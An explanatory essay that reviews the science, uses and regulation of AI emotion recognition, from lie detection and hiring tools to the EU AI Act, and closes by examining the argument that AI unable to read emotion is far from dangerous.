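Some scientists hoped that computers could settle the matter impartially. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) describes an early attempt at machine reading from 2005, in which a program rated the Mona Lisa's expression as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. Those figures depended on a list of emotions that people had given the program.

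Barrett and colleagues make this argument about the research as a whole in a 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They reviewed machine-learning studies from both camps and concluded, according to InternetUA, that the models had reproduced the assumptions and examples researchers built into them.

A researcher's choice of method can favor the result they expect. One who believes in six basic emotions might collect faces under six labels and train a network to tell them apart. The network learns whatever differences separate the six groups, so it could score just as well if the "anger" group held several unrelated kinds of face, provided that none of them looked like the faces in the other five groups. A high score therefore doesn't show that there are six emotions. A researcher who expects variety can instead let a program group the faces without labels, choose settings that allow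 many groups, and find variety.

Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, show that an earlier conclusion about emotion depended on how the data were analysed, though the data came from brains instead of faces. The earlier study had matched patterns in individual people's brains to a group's average ratings for 34 categories of emotion. Westlin and colleagues reanalysed the same data with very few assumptions about its structure, and found large differences between individuals but not the original match. Their result does not show which analysis was right, since a method that assumes less can also miss a real pattern.

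Barrett is one of the founders of constructionist theory and a co-author of that reanalysis, so she is not a neutral judge. But her criticism also applies to her own side's studies, and she and her colleagues propose that researchers test both theories on the same varied data, including voice, words and context as well as faces.

New data may still not settle the dispute, which Barrett and Theriault argue is partly philosophical. If an experiment fails to find the expected scowls, a researcher who thinks of anger as one fixed type will suspect that the experiment was sloppy, while one who thinks of anger as a varied population of events will conclude that the context was different. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger tried to reconcile the two sides by suggesting that basic emotion theory explains emotions as states that regulate the body, while constructionist theory explains feelings. Barrett,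 Atzil and colleagues (2025) replied in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* that their theory covers more than feelings.

Whichever theory is right, the practical test for a buyer of emotion software is to compare the software's output with what people report feeling.

### Scores against self-report

Few studies test models against people's own ratings of what they feel. In the speech experiment by El-Tawil and colleagues, a model's predictions tracked observers' ratings of arousal fairly well but had almost no relation to the speakers' own ratings. The results for faces are not much better.

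*Artificial intelligence analysis of facial movements and satisfaction in online medical lectures*, a 2026 study, compared students' ratings of a lecture with software measurements of how long they made each of seven facial movements. One group of 39 students attended live, and another group of 39 did not. Smiling had no reliable link with satisfaction in either group. If anything, the live students who pulled up the corners of their lips for longer were less satisfied. Lowered brows did not predict dissatisfaction.

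The only link was among live students, who were more satisfied if they spent more time blinking (p = 0.003, or 0.033 after the researchers allowed for other variables). The link may be real, but it needs repeating, because the study tested seven movements in two groups, and 14 independent tests of pure noise would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about half the time. Satisfaction with a whole lecture is also not quite an emotion, and a student can enjoy a lecture on kidney disease without smiling.

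### Twenty-seven married couples

A study of married couples drew press attention in December 2026 with a more encouraging result. In *Characterizing multidimensional facial synchrony for relationship quality detection*, Fora, Miville and colleagues (2026) measured how much two partners' faces moved together and compared this with how the partners rated their marriage, without trying to identify anyone's emotion.

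The recordings came from an older project that filmed about 150 couples between 2015 and 2017. Each couple had two ten-minute conversations, one on a topic chosen by each partner, with a camera pointed at each face. Only 27 couples had at least a minute of footage in which the software could track both faces at once, and Fora and colleagues analysed the first such minute for each couple.

The software measured 20 action units in each face 25 times a second. For every couple, the researchers divided the minute into short overlapping windows and calculated how closely each of the 20 movements rose and fell together in the two faces. The method compared only simultaneous movements, so a brow raised two seconds after the partner's did not count. Each couple's results formed a table with a row for each window and a column for each action unit. A program then placed couples with similar tables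 close together on a map and split the map into two clusters, without using the marriage ratings.

According to StudyFinds' *AI Facial Tracking Could Help Spot Troubled Marriages, Study Finds* (2026), the clusters scored 0.8 on a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct groups. Clusters built from simpler statistics, such as averages over the session, scored 0.46. These scores measure how distinct the clusters are, not their accuracy, and even very distinct clusters may not correspond to happy and unhappy marriages.

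The clusters only partly matched the couples' ratings of their marriages. Most of the 14 couples with lower ratings landed in one cluster, but fewer than half of the 13 with higher ratings landed in the other, so at least seven higher-rated couples were grouped with the lower-rated ones. At best, the clusters sorted 20 of the 27 couples correctly (74%), while labeling every couple "lower" would have been right for 14 (52%). At least a third of the couples in the supposedly troubled cluster had given their marriages higher ratings.

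Fora and colleagues set a high cut-off. Each partner could give up to 45 points, and the researchers called couples "Distressed/At-Risk" if their combined total was below 80 out of 90. If both partners answered 6 out of 7 to statements such as "Our marriage is strong" and rated their happiness at 9 out of 10, their total would be 78 and they would count as distressed. The study therefore compared very contented couples with a mixed group that may have included quite contented ones. The researchers chose the cut-off for this sample, and they chose two clusters after looking at the map, partly because two matched the two groups of ratings. These choices are reasonable for a first attempt, but Barrett and colleagues worry about choices of this kind, and only a new set of couples can show whether the pattern holds. The researchers describe their work as an early test and not a tool for assessing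 marriages.

### A difference between groups and a reading of one person

An earlier study, *The Dance of Smiles* (2024), makes it more plausible that the couples' faces held some real information. Researchers recorded 61 couples, 31 of whom were seeking treatment for their relationship, which is a more reliable sign of trouble than a score of 78 out of 90. Partners in the other 30 couples synchronized their smiles more, and over shorter intervals.

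A difference in averages can still be nearly useless for judging one couple. Suppose, with invented numbers, that contented couples average 60 on some scale of synchrony and troubled couples average 50, with a standard deviation of 12.5 in each group. Psychologists would call this a large difference, and a study of 61 couples would probably detect it. But the groups overlap so much that a counsellor who classified couples by whether they scored above or below 55 would misjudge about one in three.

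The same distinction applies to the 6 million videos and to scowls. A company that wants to know whether one advertisement makes viewers smile more than another can average over thousands of faces, which will cancel out many individual errors. Someone who wants to know whether a particular employee is angry can't do this, because they have only one face to go on.

### What better machines and more context could add

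Some failures in emotion recognition come from flaws in the program. When a program labels an older person's resting face sad and nine in ten people see that it is neutral, the information was in the picture and the program misused it. More varied training data or a better model can fix that. Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 31 points below people on clips of conversation, so the clips evidently contain information it could learn to use.

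Other failures occur because expressions don't always match feelings. An angry person may keep a blank face and a level voice, while a calm one may scowl at a screw. Measuring their faces more accurately won't show which one is angry. People have the same limit, but they often do better in daily life because they know the context, such as that the person has just lost an argument or mislaid their glasses.

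Knowing the situation can matter more than seeing the expression. If people scowl in 35% of angry moments and 10% of others, then a scowl in the middle of a quarrel, where people might be angry half the time, indicates anger with a probability of 78%. At a quiet workbench, where they might be angry 2% of the time, the same scowl indicates anger with a probability of 7%. A machine would gain far more from recognizing the situation than from measuring the eyebrows better. Vision-language models can already describe a scene, so they can use this kind of context to some extent. However, a machine that relies on the situation will also tend to misjudge people who stay calm in a quarrel.

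Knowing the individual would also help. The 35% figure is an average that may combine people who scowl whenever they are angry with people who never do. If someone scowls in 60% of angry moments and 2% of other moments, a scowl would indicate anger 77% of the time, even if they are angry only a tenth of the time. In an article for the Financial Times (2017), Barrett granted that a robot could probably learn one person's facial movements in context over a long period. She thought it far harder to generalize to everyone, since even a nod means "no" in some cultures.

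To learn one person's expressive habits, a system needs labels for that person's feelings, which only that person can provide. It would have to ask them how they felt many times, in many situations, and they would have to know the answer and be willing to give it. An employee who wants to hide their anger from the boss can keep a straight face and lie on the questionnaire.

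## Systems in use and their errors

Airports, employers and carmakers have used trained observers or software to read people's faces, but they have seldom compared the readings with what those people felt or intended. In the best-documented case, US officials expanded an airport screening program nationwide before anyone had validated its scientific basis.

### Leaked emotions and airport screening

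Ekman and Friesen proposed in 1969 that liars give themselves away through emotions they are trying to hide. In their account, a liar with a lot to lose fears being caught and tries to keep a straight face, but the fear still shows for a fraction of a second. The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* quotes Ekman's website, which calls such micro-expressions "involuntary emotional leakage".

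Spotting the expression catches liars only if they feel the emotion and their faces leak it, and if honest people don't leak the same emotion for other reasons. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because an honest traveller may be afraid of missing a flight or of not being believed. Ekman called the mistake of reading such emotion as a sign of lying the Othello error, after the husband who takes his innocent wife's distress for guilt. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) cites a survey in which deception researchers gave leakage a low rating as a way of telling lies from truths.

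The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, nevertheless built a program partly on this idea. According to Crawford's *Artificial Intelligence Is Misreading Human Emotion* (2021), Ekman sold deception-detection techniques to the agency, which used them to develop Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes how SPOT worked.

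SPOT relied on people rather than software. Officers learned 94 signs of stress, fear and deception, and gave passengers points for the signs they showed while standing in line, usually spending less than 30 seconds on each passenger. A passenger with enough points got a pat-down, a bag search and a casual conversation, which together took 13 minutes on average. If the points kept adding up, or the officers found something like a forged passport, they called the police. By fiscal year 2012, about 3,000 officers were doing this at 176 airports, and the program had cost about $900 million since fiscal year 2007.

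The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, hired a contractor to test the method. At 43 airports, the contractor compared 23,265 passengers officers had picked using SPOT with 71,589 they had picked at random. The SPOT group contained more "high-risk" passengers, meaning people who carried forged documents or serious prohibited items, or whom police arrested.

GAO judged this result inconclusive. The officers knew which passengers had been picked at random, which may have affected how they treated those passengers. Eighteen of the airports joined more than seven months after the first ones, so the two groups may also have differed in season and type of traveller. A separate analysis of the individual signs used a database that could record only eight behaviours per passenger.

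Even a sound result would not have shown that officers could detect an intention to attack a plane. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, objected in 2008 that success at finding drug smugglers or people with outstanding warrants is not success at finding terrorists. In a study of a similar program in another country, passengers whom officers had picked for their behaviour were more likely to face further questioning than random passengers, but no more likely than passengers of similar physical appearance. The researchers concluded that profiling explained the higher rate of questioning better than behaviour did.

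GAO reviewed four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies. In those studies, people correctly told lies from truths about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People with law-enforcement training did no better than others. People also tend to move their hands and feet less when they lie, although more movement is popularly taken as a sign of lying.

TSA later cut the list to 36 signs and cited 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) checked every source and found that 137 were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. Only three sources offered valid evidence for the signs TSA had cited them for. Those three supported eight signs, and the other 28 had no valid evidence among the cited sources. Another GAO report from the same year noted that TSA still had no data on whether the program worked. After ten years, the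 agency could not show that most of the signs were useful, though this does not prove that every sign is useless.

In a 2013 report cited by GAO, the research organisation RAND thought that analysts could link micro-expressions to deception by going through video frame by frame, but that this took far too many hours for a checkpoint. Software could in principle do the work quickly enough, but speed does not help to tell an honest traveller who is afraid from one who is lying.

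### Machines as lie detectors

A lie detector needs two scores, one for truths and one for lies, because a program that calls everybody a liar catches every lie. Researchers often publish only the overall accuracy, a, and the share of statements that the judge considered true, b. If half of the statements are lies, these two numbers are enough to work out the rest:

truths judged correctly = a + b − 0.5

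lies judged correctly = a − b + 0.5

*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) gives separate scores for one of those studies. In Markowitz and Levine's 2026 paper, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged 700 written statements and transcripts. The human figures come from a 2006 meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo. The scores marked "about" assume an even split of truths and lies.

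| Judge and material | Truths judged correctly | Lies judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People, many studies | 61% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, one study of recordings | 19.5% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, feelings about friends | about 79% | about 36% |
| Four models, written statements | about 63% | about 46% |

The model detected 85.8% of the lies, but it did so by labeling nearly everyone a liar. When people talked about their friends, it labeled most of them truthful. Its overall accuracy was only a little above 50% in both cases, so the setting seems to have changed how often it labeled people liars much more than how well it could tell who was lying.

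A model that readily accuses people of lying does the most harm where most people are honest. Markowitz and Levine found that Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on one set of interviews dropped to 15.9% once the share of lies was realistic. Human judges are right about those interviews more than 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model, and newer ones may not share its bias.

The 2026 experiment suggests that newer models have the same underlying difficulty. Markowitz and Levine gave the four models passages from the main works on seven theories of deception, including Ekman's, to consult before each judgment. The passages did not improve accuracy, which was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without. But the theory named in the instructions greatly changed how often the models judged statements true, from 32% under one theory to 88% under another.

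Step-by-step reasoning has not solved this either. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that reasoning models believed statements less readily than other models did, though still more readily than people. It also reports that o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's R1 recognized true statements well but lies poorly.

The transcripts contained no faces, so they were a poor test of Ekman's theory. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested two open models on silent video of faces, taken from courtroom trials and from a laboratory study in which people lied about whom they liked. Accuracy was between 50% and 52%. On the laboratory clips, one model scored 50% with an average F1 of 33.3%, which is what a program gets by labelling every clip truthful or every clip deceptive.

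Programs trained to detect lies do much better on some collections of clips. In the same study, a small network that saw only the video was right on 82% of the courtroom clips. But the same type of network scored 54% on the laboratory clips, so it had probably not found a general sign of lying in the face. The courtroom collection has only 121 clips of 56 speakers, and its labels come from verdicts. If clips of one defendant appear in both the training and the test material, a network can do well by recognizing the defendant. It could also do well by learning which types of room or camera go with a guilty verdict.

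Tests on new collections support this suspicion. *DecepGPT* (2026) describes a system that scored 88% on the courtroom clips, but when its developers trained it on two collections and tested it on a third, it averaged 60%. Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SVC 2026*, ran a contest to test how well such programs work on unfamiliar material. Eighteen teams trained programs on courtroom, laboratory and chat-show clips, and the first round of testing used clips from a British comedy game show. In the second round, the winner was right 71% of the time. The next two teams scored about 57%, with F1 scores of 8% and 11%, which means that their programs gave nearly all the clips the same answer. The winning result is the best evidence here that some of what these programs learn carries over to new material, though no other team came close to it.

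Words seem to help machines more than faces do. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) combined the results of 3,653 programs that judged whether text was deceptive and found an average accuracy of 74%, which large language models have not raised. Trained people who code statements by hand reach about 70%. The 74% may overstate accuracy in practice, because only 12% of the reports reviewed used statements whose truth anyone could verify, and accuracy was lower when researchers tested a program on a separate dataset.

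One medical result shows that software can find things in a face that people miss. *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* describes two experiments in which volunteers either felt pain from cold or faked it. Programs told the two apart 85% and 88% of the time, while human observers did so 55% and 49% of the time. In these experiments the researchers knew for certain who was in pain, and everyone was in the same situation. Neither is true at an airport, and even if faces differ between real and faked pain, they may not differ between true and false answers to a question.

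In September 2026, the Pentagon sought $30.3 million for an AI lie detector to vet staff and find insider threats (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*). Experts objected that AI would add uncertainty to an already weak test. By October, Sternstein (2026) was asking whether the Pentagon had abandoned the plan, in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*

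### Job interviews

The American company HireVue sells software that assesses video job interviews. Crawford reports that in 2014 the company began to extract micro-expressions, tone of voice and other measurements from the recordings and to compare applicants with a client's best employees. The software was therefore meant to predict job performance rather than identify emotions. A nervous applicant could still lose points without the software classifying the applicant as nervous.

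If current top performers mostly come from one group, software that compares people with them may reward whatever that group's faces and voices have in common. Outsiders could not check whether this happened because they had neither the model nor the data. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019.

HireVue dropped facial analysis in 2021 but kept assessing tone of voice. The company said its own research had found little value in the visual data once its analysis of applicants' words had improved. This is a stronger reason to doubt facial analysis than most outside criticism, because HireVue had a commercial interest in the opposite result and could compare its scores with people's job performance. But the finding rests on the company's own account. An outside audit that HireVue commissioned covered its assessments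 for early-career applicants and did not test whether facial data predicts job performance.

### Microsoft's withdrawal

Microsoft sold emotion recognition as a general service. A developer sent a photograph to its Face program and got back scores for anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and a neutral expression. The program measured how closely a face resembled labelled examples, and the customer decided how to use the scores.

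In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw its emotion recognition feature. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had a year to stop using it. Natasha Crampton, the company's head of responsible AI, cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, doubts about whether the inferences hold across uses, regions and groups of people, and privacy concerns. Microsoft kept the technology for limited purposes such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people.

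That exception makes sense because a blind person who hears that a friend is smiling gets roughly the information a sighted person would get, and can ask the friend about it. An employer who receives anger scores may never mention them to the employees. General vision-language models have since undone much of the withdrawal's effect, because anyone can upload a photograph and ask what the person seems to feel.

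### Driver monitoring

Driver monitoring has grown while these other uses have shrunk. A camera near the steering wheel tracks the driver's eyelids, gaze and head, and the car sounds a warning if the driver seems drowsy or has looked away for too long. Some systems infer drowsiness from steering instead. EU law has required drowsiness warnings in all new cars since July 2024 and distraction warnings since July 2026.

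Driver-monitoring systems measure something closer to what they are meant to detect than emotion recognition systems do. Looking at a phone is itself a distraction, so a camera can detect it without inferring a hidden state. Detecting drowsiness takes some inference, but eyelids that stay shut for a second are dangerous whatever the driver feels. Under EU rules, carmakers test drowsiness warnings on human drivers, who rate their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale. Most emotion datasets lack such self-reports. However, the carmakers run the tests themselves and submit the results to the authorities that approve new models.

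Crawford reports that Affectiva, the company behind the Affdex program, has built systems to detect distracted and "risky" drivers as well as viewers' reactions to advertisements. The evidence does not show that such systems can detect a driver's mood. A system meant to detect road rage has the same problem as any other program that infers anger from a scowl, because drivers also scowl for other reasons, such as low sun in their eyes.

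### Unequal errors

In 2018 Lauren Rhue, now at the University of Maryland, ran 400 photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial programs. Face++, a Chinese product, rated Black players as angrier than white players even when both were smiling to the same degree. Microsoft's Face program rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the difference disappeared as the smiles grew wider.

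Nobody asked the players what they felt, so their expressions could conceivably have differed in ways that a smile score misses. But two programs from different companies erred in the same direction, and an employer using either would have received worse reports about Black staff. The products have changed since then, so the audit is weak evidence about current systems.

In the 2026 draft manuscript *Do Vision Language Models See Emotions Like Humans?*, Tae, Park and Choi tested six vision-language models on 1,440 generated faces. The faces were of equal numbers of Black, white and Korean people, and of men and women, each with five emotions and a neutral expression. Accuracy differed between the best- and worst-recognized races by 3.9 percentage points in the commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and by 4.8 to 9.4 points in the smaller open ones.

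With 480 pictures for each race, a gap of four points could be largely chance, but a gap of nine probably is not. The pictures may contribute to the gaps, because an image program from the Gemini family drew the expressions and may have drawn sadness less clearly on some faces than on others, which would make every model look biased. Using that program may also have made the test easier for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the pattern differed from model to model, so the pictures cannot be the only cause.

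Tae and colleagues also report that GPT-4o scored above the 85th human percentile on versions of the eyes test with white, Black and Korean faces, so large racial differences in accuracy are not inevitable. There is not yet similar evidence for age. Age gaps can be large, as with the trained classifier that took most older people's neutral faces for sad or angry ones, but comparable figures for vision-language models are hard to find.

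Auditing these systems for sex bias is difficult because the labels may also be biased. Tae and colleagues cite research in which observers associated men's faces with anger and women's with happiness and sadness. They also cite later work in which these associations could reverse once the faces were matched for other features. If annotators label the same frown angry on a man and sad on a woman, a program that copies them will score equally well on both sexes while treating them differently. Similar concerns apply to voices. Crawford notes that emotion software flags women's speech, particularly Black women's, differently from men's.

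Culture also affects the labels. Affectiva's database covers more than 10 million people from 87 countries, but Crawford reports that the workers who labelled it were mainly in Cairo. Their judgments may be accurate for Egyptian faces but less so for Finnish ones. All 1,000 people who rated the generated faces for Tae and colleagues were Korean, so a model that disagreed with them might have agreed with raters elsewhere. A fair test would need labels from people in each culture, or ideally from the people in the pictures.

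### Character from facial features

*Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* examines how models judge character from faces. In each trial on competence, the models chose between two computer-generated versions of a face. The researchers had adjusted the shape and texture so that one version looked more competent to most people. Newer models followed the human stereotype at least as closely as GPT-4o had. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the more competent-looking face 89% of the time, GPT-5 94% and Gemini 3 Flash 96%. The researchers estimate from ratings that people would do so about 63% of the time, but they did not give people the same task.

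The models also applied the stereotype to decisions. When asked which person should run a university, receive an investment or manage a pension, GPT-5 chose the more competent-looking face 97% of the time. When asked who was more likely to be a serial killer, human trafficker or fraudster, GPT-4o chose the less trustworthy-looking face in 69% of trials. These figures overstate how often a model would make such judgments unprompted, because the researchers dropped the crime questions that GPT-4o refused to answer and the forced choice pushed the models to pick someone. They do show what a model is likely to do if a recruiter insists on a ranking.

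Reading emotion from a scowl is unreliable but has some basis, because a scowl is a current movement of the face and people scowl more often when they are angry. Jaw shape does not change with mood, and research has found that it indicates little or nothing about honesty or ability. Better cameras and more training data could therefore improve emotion recognition to some extent, but a model that gets better at judging character from faces only gets better at repeating a prejudice. The faces in these experiments did not belong to real people, so no judgment of their character could have been correct.

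People easily confuse judgments of emotion with judgments of trustworthiness. Oosterhof and Todorov found in 2008 that a trustworthy-looking face began to look happy when they exaggerated its features, and an untrustworthy-looking one began to look angry. An emotion recognition program may therefore label someone whose mouth turns down at rest as angry, and a hiring model may rate the same person as a poor candidate.

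### The rules in the European Union

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) prohibits companies from marketing or using AI systems to infer people's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for systems intended "for medical or safety reasons". The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, as Actu Alt Plus' *IA et émotions au travail* (2026) notes for France.

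Recital 18, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. It excludes the detection of physical states such as pain and fatigue, for example in pilots and drivers. It also excludes the mere detection of a smile or a frown, unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. A program that only reports raised lip corners is therefore outside the definition, but it falls under the ban if an employer uses it to find out which staff are happy.

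In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban broadly and its exceptions narrowly. The workplace includes recruitment, so a European employer could not infer applicants' emotions using facial analysis of the kind HireVue once sold. The medical exception does not cover general monitoring of staff for stress or burnout. The ban prohibits a call centre from tracking its employees' emotions, but not its customers'.

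Outside work and education, the EU AI Act permits most emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk in Annex III. The same annex lists AI polygraphs and similar tools for police and border authorities, so the Act regulates these tools without banning them. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, document how the system works, provide for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Those who use emotion recognition must generally tell the people exposed to it.

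The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. The workplace ban still applies. *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (Santiago, 2026) reports a similar statewide ban that also covers the collection of neural data. Actu Alt Plus gives its starting date as 1 January 2027 and the penalty as $500 per violation.

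### Reasons that would survive better accuracy

Recital 44 of the AI Act first gives scientific reasons for the ban. It says that emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, and even within one person, and it lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability as shortcomings. Barrett and colleagues applied the same three tests in 2019. A system that passed all of them would remove this objection and part of the concern about discrimination, since a program that is accurate for everyone would not misread Black or older employees more often than others.

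The recital then gives two reasons that do not depend on errors: the systems are intrusive, and there is an imbalance of power at work and in education. An employee who needs the job cannot realistically refuse the camera, nor can a pupil whose school has installed one. A correct reading could hurt them more than a false one, because a manager who learns that an employee is bored, resentful or afraid can act on it, and the employee cannot say that the machine was mistaken. An accurate system would also give its owner more opportunity to manipulate people.

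Accurate readings could still lead to discrimination. If a program correctly detects that an employee with depression is sad more often than colleagues are, and a manager uses the scores to decide on promotions, the employee could lose a promotion because of an illness.

The ban reflects this second group of reasons. Article 5 contains no accuracy threshold, so a company cannot avoid the ban by proving that its product works. Someone who objects to these systems only because the science is bad might prefer a rule that allowed validated ones, and that position would be reasonable for uses that employees choose freely and control themselves.

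## The argument that AI which cannot read emotion is far from dangerous

A common reassurance about AI is that machines still can't tell what a person is feeling, which any child can do, so they must be a long way from endangering humanity. This argument depends on machines reading emotion poorly, whereas the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work rests partly on reasons that would apply even if machines read it perfectly.

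### Who has made the argument

Anna Korhonen, a professor of natural language processing at Cambridge, came close to making this argument in about 2023. In Woodward's *This idea must die*, Korhonen says that machines lack "the world experience, creativity, empathy, values and social skills of humans" and that "we are still far from human-level AI". Korhonen thinks AI can do harm, but considers inequality, privacy and security more pressing concerns than a takeover.

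In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) doubted that superintelligence was near, partly because investment in self-driving cars had yet to pay off and emotional intelligence and leadership would be "harder still to replicate". Other reasons included the rising cost of data and computing power, and the models' tendency to make up facts.

In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that emotion should matter because human intelligence is one integrated system, in which emotions, desires and a sense of self are hard to separate from the rest. She expected generally intelligent AI to take "many decades, if not centuries".

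None of these three mentions facial expressions, and writers who do mention them tend to draw other conclusions. Boden (2017), a philosopher of cognitive science, called artificial general intelligence "a pipe dream" because it is too difficult. Boden grants in the same article that AI might recognize some emotions from faces and voices, but as part of an argument against robot companions for the elderly. The Next Web's *Why ‘facial expression recognition’ AI is a total scam* (2022) declares the task impossible, as a warning about harmful products. *On the Perils, Promises and Paranoia of AI*, from Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, lists identifying emotions among the things that today's narrow AI does well.

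The nearest thing to an argument linking faces to reassurance about AI is a joke. In March 2021, Biometric Update's *AI believers* put researchers' assurances that AI was not yet dangerous beside news of labelling errors in benchmark data, and suggested that the superintelligence "may not be thinking clearly when it gets here". The article was about identifying people, not recognizing their emotions.

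The full argument, that AI misreads faces and so poses no near-term threat, is therefore a reconstruction. It may be more common in conversation than in print.

### Three different arguments

People who link emotion to safety can mean three quite different things.

In the yardstick argument, emotion reading is a measure of general progress, so if AI fails at something children find easy, general intelligence must be far off. Korhonen and O'Shaughnessy both reason roughly like this, though about broader abilities than reading faces.

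The manipulation argument holds that an AI attacking humanity would have to predict, deceive or persuade people, and that it would have to read them to do so. The closest published statement is by Tony Prescott, a cognitive neuroscientist, in the World Economic Forum's *Why artificial intelligence isn’t a threat to humankind*, from early 2015. Prescott thought that a malevolent AI would have to outwit people helped by their own loyal AI. He does not mention reading emotion as part of his case, so that step is also a reconstruction.

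The no-will argument is that AI has no emotions, wants nothing, and so has no motive to harm anyone. This concerns having emotions, not recognizing them. A program could correctly label the emotion on every face without feeling anything, and people with strong emotions can still misread others.

The yardstick argument is the one that depends most on the evidence about faces. Written out in full, it has four premises:

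1. AI cannot read human emotion, though children do so easily.
2. A machine that fails at something so easy is far from general intelligence.
3. Abilities that are far off today will take decades to arrive.
4. Only a generally intelligent machine could do serious, large-scale harm.

The fourth premise is about what harm requires. Even if it is true, it is reassuring only if the other three are also true.

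### Whether the failure is real

AI reads emotion poorly in some settings but not in others. The best general models match or beat the average person on posed faces, photographs of eyes and written questions about emotion. Older Gemini models did much worse than people on clips of conversation and on negative emotions shown in gestures, though newer models may have closed some of these gaps.

The premise also overrates how well people read emotion from faces alone. Angry people often don't scowl, so a child who knows that her father is angry usually has more to go on than his face, such as the sound of a plate breaking or her memory of the last time he was angry. A machine that sees only a cropped photograph has a harder task because it lacks this context.

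A defender of the argument could concede that machines can name emotions but deny that they understand them. Potarazu (2026), in *We smile and that makes us feel happy*, gives the example of someone who says everything is fine while their tone, pauses and face suggest otherwise. People put these signals together, often without knowing how. The claim that machines do not understand emotions is a better premise than the original because researchers can test it, and the models' modest scores on sarcasm give it some support.

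Boden makes a stronger claim, that a machine's "I'm sorry you're sad about that" would be literally meaningless, however apt. That may be right, but no test result could count against it, because it would apply even to a machine that handled every conversation perfectly. The claim therefore can't be used to measure whether machines are improving.

### Whether one failure shows distance from general ability

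Mitchell's theory is the best support for the second premise. If emotion, social judgment and reasoning are parts of one system, a machine that lacks emotional competence is probably missing something that reasoning needs too. ITPro's *Don't hit the panic button just because AI hype is high* adds a possible mechanism. On this account, emotions attach values to what an animal perceives, such as edible, dangerous or funny, and these values are then stored with its memories. They are hard to infer from a bare image, and AI without such a system remains "ultimately dumb".

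Mitchell admits having no proof that general intelligence requires emotions and the biases that come with them. The evidence since 2019 goes against a strong version of the claim, because machines have gained some abilities without others that seem to accompany them in people. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (24 November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the hardest in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor". That combination would be unexpected if intelligence were tightly integrated. Mitchell could still reply that such a system is an unusually gifted specialist and that integration matters for the abilities it lacks.

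Definitions can make the second premise look stronger than it is. Mitchell quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds the best human brains in practically every field, including "social skills". By that definition, a machine with poor social skills is not superintelligent. But whatever we call it, such a machine could still be far better than any person at programming or biology.

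How much the failure reveals depends on how often a machine close to general intelligence would fail in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks general AI is equally likely to be near or far. Suppose also that a system far from it would fail at reading emotion 95% of the time and a system near it 60% of the time. Then

p(far | fails) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5) = 0.61

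The failure modestly raises the probability that general AI is far off, from 50% to 61%. But if social skill is one of the last abilities to arrive, so that even a system close to general intelligence would fail 90% of the time, the failure raises that probability only from 50% to 51%.

Many of the people who think that AI which cannot read emotion is far from dangerous also believe that social skill will come late. These beliefs are in tension, because the later social skill comes, the less we can infer from its absence about AI's other abilities.

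### Moravec's observation

The idea that things that are easy for people are hard for machines, now called Moravec's paradox, goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec. In a 1988 book, he wrote that it is fairly easy to get computers to play checkers or do intelligence tests at an adult level, but very hard or impossible to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old, and it seems hard only because people are still bad at it.

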